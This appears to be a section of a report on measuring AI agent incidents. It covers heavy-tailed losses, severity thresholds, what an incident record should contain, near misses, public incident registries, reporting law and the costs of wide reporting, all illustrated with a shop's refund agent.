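An incident count gives a $30 double payment the same weight as a deleted database. Adding up or averaging the losses accounts for severity, but works badly if severity is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Knight Capital's trading software lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, which is more than 460,000 failures at $1,000 each would have cost.

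A simple heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution. Suppose every incident costs at least $1,000, and that the chance of a loss above any larger amount x is:

**P(loss > x) = $1,000 / x**

Half of all incidents then cost less than $2,000. One in 10 costs more than $10,000, one in 100 more than $100,000 and one in 1,000 more than $1 million. Losses ten times larger are ten times rarer, so each tenfold range of sizes contributes equally to the total. If no loss can exceed $1 million, the average is about $7,900. If losses can reach $1 billion, it is about $14,800. With no limit, it is infinite. The average is the figure we would most like to know, but it depends on disasters that may not have happened yet.

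In a year with 50 incidents, there is a 95% chance that none exceeds $1 million, so most years would look mild. When an incident does exceed $1 million, it adds at least $20,000 to that year's average, and the next year will probably look like a great improvement. Comparing two years' averages would therefore mostly show which year had such an incident.

Fixing a few thresholds in advance and counting the events above each one is more reliable. The shop might count failures that cost more than $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and divide each count by the number of refunds. One enormous loss then adds only one to each count. Waymo's crash comparison similarly uses a separate rate for each level of severity.

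Counts at the top thresholds will often be zero, which is still informative if the exposure is known. If agents work 40 million task-hours without a million-dollar loss, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of such losses at about one in 13 million task-hours. The method ignores how far a loss exceeds the highest threshold, so a company should also keep a list of its largest losses and how much worse each could have been.

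The Pareto numbers are only an illustration, and nobody yet knows the real distribution for agents. Kumar and colleagues tried to record financial losses in bands but left them out of their analysis because too few sources reported them.

### What a usable record contains

To follow its own risk, a company needs to record some things about every incident and others even when nothing goes wrong. For the refund agent, the minimum would be roughly this:

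| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,640 refund requests that month, 90 above $200 | Turning counts into rates for each kind of work |
| Version | Model, prompt, policy file and tools in use at the time | Comparing failures before and after a change |
| Permissions | Could pay up to $500 per order without approval | Finding out which limits would have helped |
| Severity | $450 to the wrong customer, $300 recovered | Counting events above thresholds |
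| Detection | Paid on 3 March, noticed on 19 March by the customer | Measuring how long harm lasts and who catches it |
| Near misses | Name check blocked 15 payments | Seeing problems before they cost anything |
| Correction | Tool now compares account numbers, retested on 2 April | Checking whether the failure became rarer |

Incident reports should give the version and permissions of the agent's tools as well as its model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that reports state each tool's version, what information or services it gives access to, and whether it needs a login or a key. It also recommends that developers keep what the tool returned to the agent, because activity logs don't always include it. An investigator needs this output to tell whether the agent misread a price or the tool returned the wrong one.

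Near misses help show whether risk is changing because they are much more common than harmful cases. In the shop's fault tree, the agent selects the wrong customer about 200 times a year, and the name check and the clerk together stop all but 8 of these payments. Chance alone can move the yearly count of 8 harmful cases by about 70% in either direction, but the count of 192 near misses by only about 14%, so a change in the agent shows up much sooner in the near-miss count.

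A count of near misses can also mislead. If the clerk became careless and missed 80% of the errors that reached her instead of 40%, harmful payments would double to 16, but near misses would drop from 192 to 184. A manager who looked only at near misses would think things were improving. The shop should therefore track both numbers and their sum, which is how many times the agent made the error.

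Public registers contain little information about near misses, safeguards or the access that tools had. In the Agent Incident Registry, only 5 of the 92 records without an attacker describe cases in which nobody was harmed, which suggests that near misses almost never become public. For 390 of the 487 records, it is unclear from the sources whether a safeguard worked. Kumar and colleagues couldn't establish what access the tools had in any record. They warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates and present it as a collection of cases and a way to find gaps in tests. For example, they compared it with a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on agents and found that the benchmark has no test of failures without an attacker.

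Pan and colleagues ask registries to publish the number of deployed systems, their task-hours or their tool calls, but only the companies have those figures. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes a common form with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. For attacks on agents, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds that no reporting standard exists yet. This also affects records of malfunctions, because a company often doesn't know at first whether an agent made a mistake or followed somebody's hidden instruction.

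### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, require developers to report incidents to the authorities, though Booth notes that only the most serious or safety-critical ones meet the threshold. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, another law on advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

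A high reporting threshold makes incident counts less sensitive to changes in reporting, because severe events are harder to hide and easier to define. But it leaves out near misses and nearly everything that goes wrong at a shop where an agent handles refunds. If the agent paid the wrong customer 320 times in a year, authorities probably wouldn't hear of it under a rule that covers only the most serious cases.

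Duties on developers also miss much of the necessary information, because customers such as the shop hold many of the records of how their agents are used. Even complete reports of severe incidents don't give a rate, and the US order on crash reports has the same weakness.

### The case against wide reporting

Requiring more reports would make the record more complete, but writing them takes time. At half an hour each, reports on the refund agent's 800 failures a year would take 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one employee's time, and most would describe the same few faults. A small shop might reasonably decide that the agent was no longer worth using, even if it made fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced.

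More reports can also make the important ones harder to find. The OECD's monitor already discards about 99% of the AI-related news events it processes. Automatic sorting can shorten the list without making it more useful, as Boston and colleagues found with their auditing system.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because a detailed report can reveal customers' data, trade secrets or a weakness that attackers could exploit before anyone fixes it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that even their short public records could help people find exploits, spread disputed claims or encourage unfair comparisons between vendors. They also note that companies with good disclosure programmes become more visible. If customers take a high count as a sign of a bad product, the most honest company loses business, and other companies learn to look less closely for incidents.

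Aviation deals with part of this problem through voluntary reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which merges several reports of one event into a single incident. Protecting people who report their own mistakes removes one reason to stay silent, as in the high-reliability organisations that the Berkeley group studied. A similar scheme for agents could collect the near misses now missing from public registers, because a clerk or programmer could describe a failure without exposing an employer to bad publicity.

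However, voluntary reports can't show whether flying is getting safer. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns against using reports from its system to estimate how often events occur or whether they are becoming more common. People choose what to report, and their choices change. Protected reports can help discover that name checks fail on customers who share a name, but they are a poor way to measure how often this happens.

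A regulator could therefore require reports of every failure above a fixed severity, together with the exposure, and leave near misses to a protected voluntary scheme. For ordinary failures, it could ask for the results of random audits instead of individual reports. The shop would then send one line a quarter, such as 104 failures in 2,600 audited decisions. That would take a few minutes, reveal nothing about any customer and be more useful for measuring the trend than hundreds of incident reports.
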